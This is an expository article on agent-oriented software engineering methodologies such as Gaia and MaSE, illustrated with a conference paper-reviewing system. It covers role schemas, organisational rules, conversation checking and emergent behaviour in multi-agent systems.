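# Agent-oriented software engineering methodologies and emergent behaviour

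## Agents, methodologies and the question of emergence

Agent-oriented software engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with programs made up of many agents, which are smaller programs that run side by side, have their own objectives and work by sending one another information, requests and offers. Researchers developed it during the 1990s for jobs in which many parties act at once and no central program can control everything, such as managing air traffic, running a flexible factory or trading over the internet. By 1996 they had begun to publish methodologies that take a developer step by step from a system's requirements towards a working design. Examples include Gaia, MaSE, Tropos, Prometheus, MASSIVE and ADELFE.

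A system of agents often behaves in ways that nobody wrote into any of its parts. Researchers call this behaviour emergent when it arises from local interactions and no single agent contains a representation of it. Emergent behaviour can be harmful, but it can also be what the customer needed. Researchers disagree about whether a methodology can help developers produce useful emergent behaviour on purpose.

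### Agents and multi-agent systems

An agent is a program that is situated in an environment and acts on its own, within limits, to meet its design objectives. This definition is based on one that the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed in the 1990s. In the 2001 survey *Agent orientation in software engineering*, Weiß found growing agreement that such a definition was useful, but much disagreement over the details.

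Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents* uses a thermostat as its minimal example of an agent. The thermostat senses whether the room is too cold or the temperature is OK, and it can turn the heating on or off. Even this agent has only partial control of its environment, because the heating may not warm the room if the door is open. Wooldridge reserves the term "intelligent agent" for programs that respond promptly to changes, take the initiative in pursuing a goal, and deal with other agents whose goals may differ from their own. In Wooldridge's account, it is easy to build a program that only pursues goals or only reacts, but hard to build one that balances the two.

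The same chapter models an agent as a function $action : S^{*} \to A$, where $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in and $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent. The function takes the sequence of states so far and returns the next action. The chapter models the environment as a function $env : S \times A \to \wp(S)$, which takes the current state and the agent's action and returns the set of states that could follow. Together the two functions allow certain histories ($s_0$, $a_0$, $s_1$, $a_1$, $s_2$ and so on), and a property that holds in all of them is an invariant of the agent in that environment. For example, an engineer who builds a controller for a nuclear reactor wants "the reactor does not blow up" to be an invariant. If a hundred agents share an environment, the other ninety-nine are part of $env$ for each agent, so nobody can establish an invariant for one agent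 without knowing what all the others do.

A multi-agent system consists of several interacting agents and their environment. According to Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, its developer has to consider the agents' interactions and organisational relations as well as the agents themselves. The interactions range from passing on information to long negotiations. The agents may be related as peers in a team or as manager and subordinate.

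### The reviewing example

Managing an academic conference is a standard example in the field. Authors submit papers, a programme chair distributes them among reviewers, and the reviews determine which papers go into the programme. The *Gaia Agent Model Example* describes such a system. *A Value-Sensitive Approach to Agent-Oriented Software Engineering* (Detweiler, Hindriks and Jonker, 2010) uses another to compare Tropos with a method for designing around human values, and *Meta-Models, Environment and Layers* (Molesini, 2008) develops one from requirements to implementation.

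Suppose a conference receives 200 papers and needs three reviews of each, or 600 in all. The chair has recruited 110 reviewers, each willing to take at most six papers, so they can write up to 660 reviews. If ten reviewers drop out, there is no spare capacity. Reviewers may not judge their own papers or those of co-authors or close colleagues, and all reviews are due on a fixed date. Software agents must assign the papers, with one agent acting for each reviewer. The developer decides what other agents to include and which agents communicate with each other.

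The example also shows how an agent differs from an object, the basic unit of programs in languages such as Java. An object bundles data with the operations on them, called methods. An object representing a reviewer might hold a list of papers and have a method for adding one. Any other part of the program can call that method, and the method then runs, so a seventh paper goes onto the list just as the first six did. A reviewer agent instead receives a request to take the paper. Its own code checks the remaining capacity and the conflicts of interest, and then accepts, refuses or proposes a swap. It can also act without a request, for instance by offering its last free place to the chair two days before the deadline.

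Of course, a programmer could put the capacity check inside the object's method. Wooldridge grants this, and answers that such a check is something the programmer adds, since the object model itself has no notion of refusing. Objects in the standard model also share a single thread of control, whereas each agent has at least one of its own. Weiß puts the difference in terms of what each thing encloses: an object encloses its identity, its state and what it does if something calls it, and an agent encloses in addition the "when", "why", "with whom" and "whether at all". This matters most where the parts have no common goal. Reviewers would like a few papers close to their own work, and the chair would like every paper covered, including the dull ones. (To say that an agent "decides" means only that its own code makes the selection. Weiß warns that the everyday sense of "agent" misleads newcomers,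 and the same goes for "decide".)

### What goes on inside a BDI agent

One widely used internal design for agents is BDI, in which a developer programs the agent in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the data the agent holds about its environment, which may be out of date or wrong. Desires are the goals it could pursue, some of which may conflict. Intentions are the plans it has committed to. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, sketched an early architecture of this type, in which an agent's existing plans limit how much more it needs to reason. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned the idea into a loop. The agent reads its queue of events, generates options, adds some of them to its intentions, and carries out an action if one is due. It then collects new events, drops every intention that has succeeded or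 become impossible, and starts again. In practice the developer writes a library of plans beforehand, each with a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a body of actions and subgoals. For example, a reviewer agent might have a plan that is triggered by a request to review. The condition would be that the agent has capacity and no conflict, and the body would be to accept the request and set aside time.

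Agents keep a separate store of intentions because the world changes while they compute. An agent that recalculates the best choice at every step spends its time calculating, while one that never reconsiders carries on with a plan even after it has become hopeless. Rao and Georgeff describe an air traffic system of up to seventy or eighty agents, then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. Its sequencing agent kept to a landing order until all the aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer make its slot, rather than recalculating whenever the wind changed. The right degree of commitment depends on how fast the environment changes. In experiments by Kinny and Georgeff that Wooldridge reports, agents that never reconsidered did better when the environment changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered constantly did better when it changed fast.

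### What a methodology contains

A methodology is a connected set of methods for building software. According to Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández in *Understanding Agent-Oriented Software Engineering methodologies* (2015), a method provides a notation and vocabulary for writing the design down, procedures for particular tasks, and guidelines for checking the result. Tools automate some of the routine work. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández distinguish all this from the process, which sets the activities and their order, though agent methodologies usually come with a process. They would call a drawing notation with some advice attached a method at most, not a methodology.

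Five phases recur in these methodologies, under varying names. In the requirements phase, the developer finds out what the system has to do and for whom. For the conference, that includes "every paper has three reviews by the deadline" and qualities that are harder to specify, such as a fair spread of work. Analysis restates the problem in terms a design can use, typically goals, roles and interactions. At this stage the developer records that something must check conflicts and something must chase late reviews, but does not yet decide which program does each. (Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández do not treat analysis as a separate phase and place its tasks under requirements or design.) In architectural design, the developer decides the types of agent, how many there are of each, and which communicate. This includes choosing between one agent that assigns all 200 papers and 110 agents that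 bargain over them.

Detailed design covers each agent's data and plans and the exact messages agents exchange. For example, it determines whether a sender asks again or goes elsewhere if a reviewer agent has not answered a request by the next day. Implementation turns the design into code. Testing, installation and maintenance come afterwards, and Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández found that in 2015 agent methodologies were only starting to deal with them.

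Several agent methodologies borrow their process from the Unified Process, a standard process for object-oriented software that Ivar Jacobson, Grady Booch and James Rumbaugh set out in 1999. It divides a project into four phases: inception (deciding whether the project is worth doing), elaboration (settling the main requirements and the architecture), construction, and transition to the users. Each phase contains one or more iterations, and every iteration includes requirements, analysis, design, implementation and testing in different proportions. An early iteration is mostly requirements work but may produce some running code, while a late one is mostly coding and testing, with a few requirements still changing. Use cases, which are short descriptions of how a user gets something done with the system, link these activities. The best-known version is the Rational Unified Process, a commercial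 product. Under the older "waterfall" process, a team finishes each activity before starting the next and so sees the system run only near the end, which is a serious handicap when the software's overall behaviour is hard to foresee.

### Six methodologies

The six methodologies differ mostly in the notion that each puts at the centre.

- Gaia treats the system as an organisation of roles. It comes from Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, in *The Gaia Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (2000), and Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge (2003), in *Developing multiagent systems*, extended it.
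- MaSE, which Scott DeLoach and colleagues published in 2001, arranges the system's goals in a hierarchy and derives from them the roles that agents will play.
- Tropos, which John Mylopoulos and Jaelson Castro introduced in 2000 and a larger group described in full in 2004, begins with the people and organisations around the system, their goals and their dependence on one another.
- Prometheus, which Lin Padgham and Michael Winikoff presented in 2002, takes the developer down to the plans and events inside BDI agents.
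- MASSIVE, by Jürgen Lind (2000), describes a system from seven viewpoints, which Gómez-Sanz and Pavón, in *Methodologies for Developing Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), list as environment, task, role, interaction, society, architecture and system.
- ADELFE, which Carole Bernon, Marie-Pierre Gleizes and colleagues in Toulouse presented in 2002, is for systems that have to adapt while they run, and cooperation between agents is its guiding rule.

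Small university teams stood behind most agent methodologies, as Molesini noted in 2008, and many were at an early stage and poorly documented.

All six predate the large-language-model programs that most people now call agents. According to Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, the two kinds of agent differ in where their behaviour comes from. Programmers wrote the older agents' beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, whereas a language-model agent's behaviour comes from what the model learned in training, which nobody can easily inspect, and from its prompts, memory and tools. Opinions differ on how much of the older work still applies. *A Research Roadmap for Augmenting Software Engineering Processes and Software Products* (2025) recommends returning to it and cites Gaia as an example. *4D-ARE* (2026) objects that these methodologies produce specifications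 for code, while developers configure language-model agents through prompts. That seems right about detailed design and implementation, but it applies much less to an analysis of roles, permissions and protocols, which doesn't specify how an agent works internally.

### Requirements and emergent behaviour

The 200 papers can be assigned to reviewers in two ways. In the first, the chair's agent collects every reviewer's expertise, conflicts and capacity, computes an assignment and sends it out. If the assignment is good, it is because the developer gave that agent a procedure for finding good assignments. In the second, the reviewer agents offer, refuse and exchange papers with one another, and no agent holds the whole assignment. If the load still evens out and every paper gets its three reviewers, the system has produced a useful result that is not specified in any of its agents.

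Factories have faced the same choice. Jennings describes plants that ran on a central daily schedule, which usually became unworkable after the first machine failures. Some companies then gave each part and each machine an agent, and let the part agents negotiate with the machine agents for the operations they needed. Jennings reports higher throughput and better resistance to failure, but gives no figures.

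Bargaining can also go wrong. The attractive papers may find reviewers within an hour while forty others have none two days before the deadline, or two agents may pass the same paper back and forth. Jennings regards this as an inherent drawback of the agent approach, because predicting the behaviour of the whole system from its components is very hard and sometimes impossible. Developers cope by using protocols that they can analyse mathematically, fixing the organisation in advance, or restricting how agents may interact. These measures make the system more predictable but, as Jennings admits, reduce the flexibility that was the reason for using agents.

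Useful emergent behaviour does exist, and people have built it deliberately. Wooldridge retells a design by the researcher Luc Steels for robots that collect rock samples and bring them back to a mothership. The robots cannot send each other messages, and the samples lie in clusters. Each robot follows six rules in order of priority:

1. Turn away from obstacles.
2. Drop samples on reaching the ship.
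3. When carrying samples elsewhere, drop two radioactive crumbs and head for the ship by following its signal.
4. Pick up any sample found.
5. On sensing crumbs, pick one up and move away from the ship.
6. Otherwise wander at random.

Robots that return with samples strengthen a trail, and others follow it to the cluster. Once the cluster is exhausted, the trail disappears because every robot that follows it removes crumbs and none comes back to lay more. No robot has a map or a rule about trails as such. Steels found the performance close to optimal in many situations.

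Steels arrived at the rules by ingenuity, partly inspired by ants. Wooldridge writes of agents of this type that "there is no principled methodology for building such agents", only experiment, trial and error. Methodologies mostly work by breaking requirements down until each piece belongs to some role or agent, whereas emergent behaviour by definition belongs to none of them. Jochen Fromm has argued that such methods cannot produce emergent behaviour, but ADELFE's developers claim that theirs can.

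## Roles and organisations: Gaia

Gaia divides a system into roles that different agents can fill, much as different people can fill a post in a company. Wooldridge and colleagues designed the 2000 version for systems whose agents all work towards one goal. Zambonelli and colleagues extended it in 2003 to cover systems that other people's agents, with their own interests, can join. Cernuzzi, Juan and colleagues (2004), in *The Gaia Methodology*, call Gaia the first complete methodology for analysing and designing multi-agent systems. In both versions the developer produces a series of models, which are documents in a set form, and passes them to programmers.

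### The role schema

Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, the 1999 conference paper behind the 2000 article, compare a role to a public office such as prime minister. The office has the same duties and powers whoever holds it. One person may hold several offices, and several people may hold posts of the same kind, as salespeople do. A developer starts the analysis phase by listing the system's roles with a sentence or two on each, then writes down how the roles interact, and then goes back to fill in the details. Those details go into a form called a role schema, whose main entries are:

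- responsibilities, which are what the holder of the role must do and what it must keep true
- permissions, which are the information the holder may read, change or create
- activities, which are steps the holder carries out alone
- protocols, which are patterns of interaction with other roles

The 1999 paper had no separate entry for activities. In its running example, a role called CoffeeFiller keeps an office coffee machine full, and one of the role's "protocols" only compares the coffee stock with a threshold, without involving anyone else.

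The developer defines each protocol in an interaction model, giving its purpose, the role that starts it, the role that responds, the information going in and out, and any processing the starting role does. In the reviewing example, a protocol called ReturnReview might start with the reviewer role, which checks that the form is complete and sends it to the role that allocated the paper. The definition leaves out individual messages, so a single definition of an auction covers every sequence of prices and bids that could occur.

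Responsibilities come in two types. A liveness responsibility is something the holder must bring about, such as refilling the machine whenever it is empty. A safety responsibility is an invariant that must hold while the role lasts, like the one for the nuclear reactor. Developers write safety responsibilities as a list of conditions on the data in the permissions entry. They write liveness responsibilities as an expression, built with seven operators, that puts the role's activities and protocols in order.

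| Expression | Meaning | Example from the conference |
|---|---|---|
| $x.y$ | $x$, then $y$ | receive a paper, then return a review |
| $x \mid y$ | $x$ or $y$ | accept a paper or refuse it |
| $x^{*}$ | $x$ any number of times, or never | answer reminders |
| $x^{+}$ | $x$ at least once | work on the review form |
| $x^{\omega}$ | $x$ over and over without end | check for new messages |
| $[x]$ | $x$ once or not at all | ask for a later deadline |
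| $x \parallel y$ | $x$ and $y$ interleaved | answer reminders while working on the form |

The expression for the coffee role is

$$\mathrm{CoffeeFiller} = (\mathrm{Fill}.\mathrm{InformWorkers}.\mathrm{CheckStock}.\mathrm{AwaitEmpty})^{\omega}$$

The agent fills the machine, tells the workers it has done so, checks the stock, waits until the machine is empty, and repeats the cycle forever. Its safety responsibility is $coffeeStock > 0$, meaning that the stock must never run out.

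### A schema for a reviewer

In the schema below, the role covers a single paper, so an agent with six papers plays it six times. An agent that refuses a paper does not take on the role for it.

| Entry | REVIEWER |
|---|---|
| Description | Obtains a review of one paper and returns it by the deadline |
| Protocols | ReceivePaper, AnswerReminder, ReturnReview |
| Activities | FillReviewForm |
| Permissions | reads *paper*, *deadline* and *today*; changes *reviewForm* and *formStatus* (open or returned) |
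| Liveness | $\mathrm{REVIEWER} = \mathrm{ReceivePaper}.(\mathrm{FillReviewForm}^{+} \parallel \mathrm{AnswerReminder}^{*}).\mathrm{ReturnReview}$ |
| Safety | $formStatus = returned \Rightarrow complete(reviewForm)$ |
| Safety | $today > deadline \Rightarrow formStatus = returned$ |

Under the liveness expression, the agent receives the paper, then enters the human reviewer's marks and comments in the form, in one or more sittings, while answering any reminders that arrive. It then returns the form, and the role ends. Under the safety conditions, the form must be complete when it is returned and must be back by the deadline.

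The deadline has to go under safety because liveness expressions specify the order of activities but not their dates. An agent that returned its review a year late would still satisfy the expression. The schema also doesn't cover the human reviewer falling ill. If that happened, the agent would break the second condition, and the developer would have to add a protocol for handing the paper back.

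The notation leaves gaps in larger examples too. Wooldridge and colleagues describe a system for British Telecom that prepares quotes for network installations. Its QuoteManager role has the customer vetted while it collects the customer's requirements. According to the liveness expression, it then either stops or goes on to cost the service. The safety conditions forbid quotes for customers with bad credit ratings and for illegal services. But neither the liveness expression nor the safety conditions link stopping early to a bad rating, so an agent that turned every customer away would satisfy both, and only the description in ordinary English rules it out.

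### From roles to agents

In the design phase of the 2000 version, the developer uses three models to turn roles into programs. The agent model lists the types of agent, the roles each type plays, and the number of agents of each type. *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering for Internet Applications*, by Zambonelli, Jennings and colleagues, applies this model to a large conference. A paper partitioner divides the submissions among the members of the programme committee. A review allocator finds three reviewers for each paper in one member's share, and a review collector ranks the reviews and makes the final selection. The chair's agent plays the roles of partitioner and collector. Each committee member's agent plays allocator and sometimes reviewer, and each outside referee's agent plays reviewer.

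Suppose that the 110 reviewers in the reviewing example are ten committee members and 100 outside referees. The agent model then has one chair agent, ten member agents and 100 referee agents, and each member agent has to find 60 reviews for its 20 papers. Wooldridge and colleagues intended Gaia for systems of fewer than 100 agents, each a fairly large program, so these 111 agents slightly exceed its scope. The developer can also give a range, such as three to ten agents for vetting customers in the British Telecom system. Putting several roles into one agent saves computing resources but makes the agent harder to understand.

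The services model lists the blocks of work that each agent carries out, with the inputs, outputs, preconditions and postconditions of each block. Other agents cannot call these services as they could call an object's methods. A reviewer needs only one service, which runs from the arrival of the paper to the return of the form. Its inputs would be the paper and the deadline, its output would be the completed form, and its postcondition would be that the form is complete.

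The acquaintance model is a directed graph with an arrow from one agent type to another if the first sends messages to the second. It does not cover what the messages contain or when agents send them. Designers use it mainly to find bottlenecks. For example, the chair's agent would exchange messages with 110 other agents if it dealt with every reviewer itself, but with committee members in between it exchanges messages with only ten.

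### Systems that outsiders can join

Zambonelli and colleagues list several ways this design could fail at a real conference. A referee may insist on using a personal agent that the developer has never seen. An author's agent could take the role of reviewer for the author's own paper. A reviewer could collect many papers to gain influence over the programme, or lie to get out of work. Committee members look for referees separately, so they might not notice that one referee had accepted papers from several of them. The 2000 version has no place for rules about such things, because it assumes that the developer knows every agent in advance and that all agents cooperate.

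Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge proposed the main remedies in *Organisational Abstractions for the Analysis and Design of Multi-Agent Systems*, and the 2003 article built them into Gaia. The analysis phase now ends with preliminary roles and interactions, which developers complete only after choosing how to organise the system. They make this choice in a separate phase, architectural design, before the detailed design of agents and services. The list of the later version's tasks and models in *Multi-Agent Systems as Computational Organizations* includes no acquaintance model, presumably because the organisational structure now shows who deals with whom.

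The analysis phase also gains an environment model, which lists the resources that agents share. *Identify Environment Model*, a guide to this step, describes them as variables or tuples (small records) that agents can read, change or consume. At the conference, a reviewer's agent would read a paper and change a review form. If the chair posted review requests as tuples, an agent that took one would consume it, so no other agent could take it.

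Organisational rules are responsibilities of the organisation as a whole. According to *Identify Organizational Rules*, safety rules are invariants that hold at all times, and liveness rules govern the order in which things happen. The two rules below come from *Gaia Organizational Rules Example*. The safety rule is

$$\neg(\mathrm{REVIEWER}(paper(x)) \mid \mathrm{AUTHOR}(paper(x)))$$

In words: for any paper $x$, no agent may be both its reviewer and its author. (The bar has to mean "and also" here. In liveness expressions it means "or", and on that reading the rule would ban everyone from either role.) The liveness rule is

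$$\mathrm{REVIEWCOLLECTOR} \rightarrow \mathrm{DOPROGRAM}$$

This rule means that an agent may play the role of setting up the conference programme only after an agent has played the role of collecting the reviews. The developer could not easily put either rule into a single role schema, because each concerns a relation between two roles.

The same page has a rule, $\mathrm{REVIEWER}(paper(i))^{3+}$, that agents must play the reviewer role at least three times for each paper. The developer has to add another rule to stop a referee from reviewing the same paper twice. Zambonelli and colleagues call a requirement like the first a social task, since no single reviewer can meet it alone. The rule specifies the result but not how the agents reach it. In the large-conference design, the developer specifies that too, by making each review allocator responsible for finding three reviewers for every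 paper in its share.

Because writing a rule down does not enforce it, Zambonelli and colleagues suggest sending all messages through a shared medium that developers program with the rules. The medium could detect an agent trying to collect too many papers and shut it out of the protocol for obtaining them. Zambonelli and colleagues also describe Fishmarket, an auction system that pairs every participant with a controller agent, which passes on the participant's messages and makes the participant follow the auction's conventions.

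### Choosing a structure

An organisational structure consists of a topology (which roles deal with which) and a control regime (how they divide and direct the work). The 2000 version of Gaia has no separate step for choosing one, so the structure follows from the roles the analyst defines. Zambonelli and colleagues argue that the developer should choose the structure first and derive the complete roles from it. They give three criteria: efficiency, how easily the structure allows the developer to enforce the rules, and similarity to the human organisation that the system serves. They warn against simply copying the human organisation, because that organisation may work badly, the software may change how people work, and an arrangement that is efficient for people may not be efficient for programs.

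One example used to explain Gaia is a production line that paints metal parts, with one agent in charge of each of four stages. The obvious structure is a chain of equals in which each agent deals with its neighbours. But a fault that requires all four to act together may need a response before they can agree on one. The developer might then add a fifth agent to coordinate the others. A catalogue of common structures would save developers from working out such designs from scratch each time.

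Zambonelli and colleagues also define the relationships that can make up a structure. If role $r$ controls role $r'$, then $r'$ performs any service that $r$ demands. Control is transitive and runs in one direction, so if the chair controls the committee members and they control the reviewers, then the chair controls the reviewers and no reviewer controls the chair. Peers have equal status. A benevolent agent helps another whenever this does not interfere with its own goals. One agent may also depend on another for something, or agents may belong to the same organisation. A reviewer who may refuse a paper is therefore not under the chair's control, and benevolence describes the relationship better. A developer who set up the conference as a hierarchy of control would remove the power to refuse that distinguished reviewer agents from objects.

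### Decisions at design time

By the end of detailed design, the developer has settled nearly everything about the organisation.

| What the developer decides at design time | Where | What remains open until run time |
|---|---|---|
| Which roles exist and what each must do | role model | how often repeatable steps occur, and how interleaved steps alternate |
| Which data each role may read or change | permissions, environment model | the data themselves |
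| Which role starts each protocol, and with whom | interaction model | the actual messages |
| Which combinations and orders of roles to forbid | organisational rules | which agents come and go within the rules |
| Whether agents form a hierarchy or a group of peers | organisational structure | nothing |
| Which type of agent plays which roles | agent model | the number of agents, if the developer gave a range |

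Agents still decide at run time which reviewer gets which paper, but they cannot create a role or change who reports to whom. (In O-MaSE, a later extension of MaSE, agents can at least take on different roles at run time.) Researchers disagree about whether such a fixed organisation leaves room for emergent behaviour.

A developer could also use Gaia to specify reviewers who bargain over papers, by giving the reviewer role protocols for offering and swapping them. The bargaining would then have to satisfy the rule about three reviews. None of Gaia's models would show whether it does, so the developer would have to build and run the system, or a simulation of it, to find out.

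### Changing the organisation later

Conferences vary in size from year to year, and the organisers may learn how many papers they have only a few days before reviewing begins. *Adaptive organizational changes in agent-oriented methodologies* (Cernuzzi and Zambonelli, 2011) uses this problem to compare methodologies. At a small conference, the chair distributes the papers among the committee members. At a medium-sized one, two or three co-chairs first divide the papers among themselves by negotiating as equals. A large one needs a new role, ReviewPartitioner, whose holder sorts the papers by subject and passes each group to a vice-chair.

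Designers who use Gaia can keep all their analysis models when they switch from the small design to the large one. They choose the new structure, add ReviewPartitioner at the top, and reuse the existing roles and interactions under each vice-chair. The reviewer schema above, for example, can stay the same because a reviewer returns the form to whichever agent plays the role of allocator, whether that is the chair's agent or a committee member's. Designers still have to revise the final role and interaction models, and with them the agent and services models.

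The other methodologies need more rework, according to Cernuzzi and Zambonelli. Tropos designers have to return to their first diagrams of actors and goals and perhaps rethink the whole analysis. In PASSI, which grew out of work on robots, the new role means revising a series of models, from the identification of roles to the behaviour of each agent. In INGENIAS, which follows the Unified Process, designers go back to the first sketch of the organisation and repeat the steps that follow. The detailed comparison omits MaSE and Prometheus because in both the structure arises only implicitly from the roles or agents and their interactions.

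These judgements rest on a single example that Cernuzzi and Zambonelli worked through on paper, without measuring anyone's time, and Zambonelli helped to create the 2003 version of Gaia. The argument is still coherent, because changes in size mostly affect the structure, which Gaia keeps apart from the analysis. But if the organisers began to require four reviews per paper, the designer would have to change an organisational rule, which is part of the analysis, and the allocator role that puts the rule into practice.

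Cernuzzi and Zambonelli also criticise Gaia for having a process that resembles the waterfall and no guidelines for maintenance. The lack of guidelines is serious because maintenance accounts for almost 60% of the lifetime cost of a conventional information system, by an older estimate that they quote. They leave open how a change in the design should carry over into a program that is already running, which the organisers would need to know with a few days to go.

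They confine the comparison to systems that a designer changes from outside. For systems that reorganise themselves, they think a methodology could perhaps only document whatever structure the agents have arrived at. Cernuzzi, Molesini and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptable Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly treat reorganisation after deployment as a design problem.

### Implementation and tools

Gaia stops before implementation, leaving developers to use conventional methods, such as object-oriented design, to work out how an agent carries out its services. Gaia is therefore compatible with any kind of agent, including BDI agents, but gives no help with an agent's beliefs and plans. Wooldridge and colleagues concede that if programmers discover a problem best solved at the level of roles, the developer may have to repeat the whole process. Others have tried to extend Gaia to implementation. *The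 Gaia2JADE Process for Multi-Agent Systems Development*, for example, sets out how to implement Gaia models with JADE, a software platform for agents.

As first published, Gaia had no tools of its own either. Without a tool, developers have to check by hand that, for example, every protocol in a liveness expression is defined in the interaction model, or that the review allocator's schema is consistent with the rule about three reviews. Cernuzzi and Zambonelli presented a tool, Gaia4E, in 2009. Wooldridge and colleagues thought in 1999 that a methodology needed a precise formal semantics, but left that for later work. Gaia's notation has not helped it spread. In *Experiencing AUML in the Gaia Methodology*, Cernuzzi and Zambonelli (2004) considered the notation probably less powerful than AUML, an agent-oriented version of the standard diagrams software engineers use, and perhaps less acceptable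 to industry.

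## Goals assigned to roles: MaSE

MaSE (Multiagent Systems Engineering) starts a step earlier than Gaia, with the system's goals, and nearly every role exists to achieve one or more of them. Scott DeLoach began the work at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, and *Multiagent Systems Engineering* (DeLoach, Wood and Sparkman, 2001) presented it as a general-purpose methodology. MaSE also goes further than Gaia towards a running program, because it covers each agent's internal design and its tool, agentTool, can generate code.

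### Seven steps

The first three steps make up the analysis phase and the last four the design phase.

| Step | Model produced | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing goals | goal hierarchy diagram | the system's goals, with subgoals under them |
| Applying use cases | use cases and sequence diagrams | examples of the system at work, and the messages between roles in each |
| Refining roles | role model and concurrent task models | the roles, their goals, and the tasks by which they achieve them |
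| Creating agent classes | agent class diagram | the types of agent, the roles each plays, and who talks to whom |
| Constructing conversations | communication class diagrams | the exact exchange of messages between two agents |
| Assembling agent classes | agent architecture diagrams | the components inside each type of agent |
| System design | deployment diagram | the number of agents of each type and the computers they run on |

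In *An Overview of the Multiagent Systems Engineering Methodology*, Wood and DeLoach (2001) limited the first version of MaSE to closed systems with at most about ten agent classes, in which agents talk in pairs and none appears or disappears during a run. The conference would fit the limit on classes, since its many reviewer agents can share one class, but it would break the last assumption if ten reviewers dropped out halfway.

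### From a goal to a conversation

In *The MaSE Methodology*, DeLoach uses the example of a conference system whose overall goal is to produce the conference papers. In its goal hierarchy, goal 1.2.1 is to partition the papers into groups and goal 1.2.2 is to assign papers to reviewers. The developer keeps methods out of the hierarchy. "Partition the papers" is a goal, but "group the papers by keyword" is not, because it specifies how to partition them. Goals defined this way tend to change less than the procedures that achieve them.

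In the second step, the developer would write a use case in which an agent asks a reviewer to take some papers and the reviewer accepts. In a negative use case, which describes something going wrong, the reviewer would refuse. The sequence diagrams for the two cases show which roles must be able to exchange messages.

In the third step, goal 1.2.2 goes to a role called Assigner. One role per goal is the usual pattern, though closely related goals can share a role. A few roles have no goal at all, such as Author, which only connects the system to the human author. The developer then describes how the Assigner does its work in a concurrent task model, a diagram of states and of the messages that move the task from one state to the next. The Assigner's task runs as follows:

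1. A message from the Partitioner role arrives with a list of papers.
2. The task computes a list of reviewers for the papers.
3. It takes the first reviewer on the list and sends a *reviewPapers* message.
4. It waits for a reply. After *decline*, it goes back to step 2 and computes a new list for the remaining papers. After *accept*, it records the reviewer's name against the papers.
5. If reviewers remain on the list, it returns to step 3. Otherwise it tells the Partitioner that the assignment is complete.

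DeLoach does not define the computation in step 2. This computation accounts for most of the difficulty because it would have to respect conflicts of interest, the limit of six papers and the need for three reviews. The task also waits in step 4 until the reviewer responds, although a developer could use MaSE's timers to end the wait.

In the fourth step, the developer assigns the roles to agent classes. The class PC Member (for "programme committee") plays both Assigner and Reviewer, and PC Chair plays Partitioner and two later roles. If two roles exchange messages, there is a conversation between the agents that play them, so the Assigner's task produces two conversations, one with the chair's agent and one with the agent of whichever member it asks for reviews.

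The fifth step defines each conversation as a pair of state machines, one for the agent that starts it and one for the agent that responds. For the request to review, the first machine would send *reviewPapers*, wait, and end when it receives *accept* or *decline*. The second would receive the request, check capacity and conflicts, and send one of the two replies. The developer also adds precautions at this step, such as the timer in Wood and DeLoach's example, after which the waiting agent sends *cancel* and stops.

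In the second-to-last design step, the developer either uses a ready-made internal architecture such as BDI or lets agentTool derive one in which each task becomes a component of the agent. In the last step, a deployment diagram shows how many PC Member agents there are and which computers they run on.

The developer can follow these links in either direction, from goal 1.2.2 to the conversation or back. If a task serves no goal, either the task is superfluous or the developer has overlooked a goal. The links establish only that some agent is responsible for each goal, so DeLoach goes too far when he contends that the system will meet its goals if every goal has a role and every role has an agent class. If all the suitable reviewers refuse a paper, it will have no reviews even though every link is in place.

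The rule also leaves no place for a result that reviewers produce together, such as an even load reached by bargaining. The developer would have to give that goal to one role, perhaps one that monitors everyone's load, and would then be close to designing a central procedure for assigning papers.

### Checking conversations

agentTool can test conversations before anyone writes the program. It translates the state machines into Promela, a language for describing processes that run side by side, and passes the result to Spin, a model checker. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. agentTool uses it to find deadlocks (each side waiting for the other), loops that make no progress, syntax errors, and messages or states that never come into use. It then highlights the fault in the diagram. Lacey's thesis of 2000 supplied the first version as a proof of concept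 that covered some of the important properties.

Exhaustive search is valuable here because faults in conversations often depend on timing. Suppose a developer adds a timer to the Assigner's side only. If the reviewer's agent accepts just after the timer runs out, it waits for papers from an agent that has already ended the conversation. A search of all possible orderings will find this fault, which a hundred trial runs might miss.

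A clean result from agentTool means that the two halves of each conversation fit together, not that the conversations achieve anything. If the only suitable reviewers are full, the Assigner can ask, be refused, compute a new list and ask again until the deadline passes, and each conversation still ends correctly. None of the faults on agentTool's list concerns the number of reviews a paper has.

Spin itself could check a property like "every paper ends up with three reviewers", but the developer would have to model the whole system, including the procedure that DeLoach leaves undefined. The number of states also rises so steeply with the number of agents that Spin could not come close to checking a model of 110 reviewers without drastic simplification.

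### O-MaSE

Like Gaia, MaSE fixes the organisation at design time. DeLoach and García-Ojeda (2010), in *O-MaSE*, put this first among its faults, since agents had little ability to change roles, whatever their capabilities. They also call the MaSE process "utterly inflexible" because it prescribed one strict series of models. Its successor, O-MaSE (organisation-based MaSE), provides fragments, such as modelling goals or modelling roles, which a team combines into its own method under set rules. A new version of the tool, agentTool III, supports this.

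O-MaSE deals with the fixed organisation by supporting systems that model their own organisation and use the model while they run. DeLoach, Oyenan and Matson (2008) call this model OMACS in *A capabilities-based model for adaptive organizations*. Its main elements are goals, roles, agents and capabilities. A capability is anything an agent needs for a role, such as a sensor, access to a database or an algorithm. The designer specifies which capabilities each role requires and scores each role from 0 to 1 on how well it achieves each goal. Each agent also has a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of each of its capabilities, and this score can change during the run.

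### Scoring an assignment

The system first works out how well agent $a$ can play role $r$. By default, the score is 0 if the agent lacks any required capability, and otherwise it is the average quality of the required ones:

$$capable(a,r) = \frac{1}{|requires(r)|}\sum_{c \,\in\, requires(r)} possesses(a,c)$$

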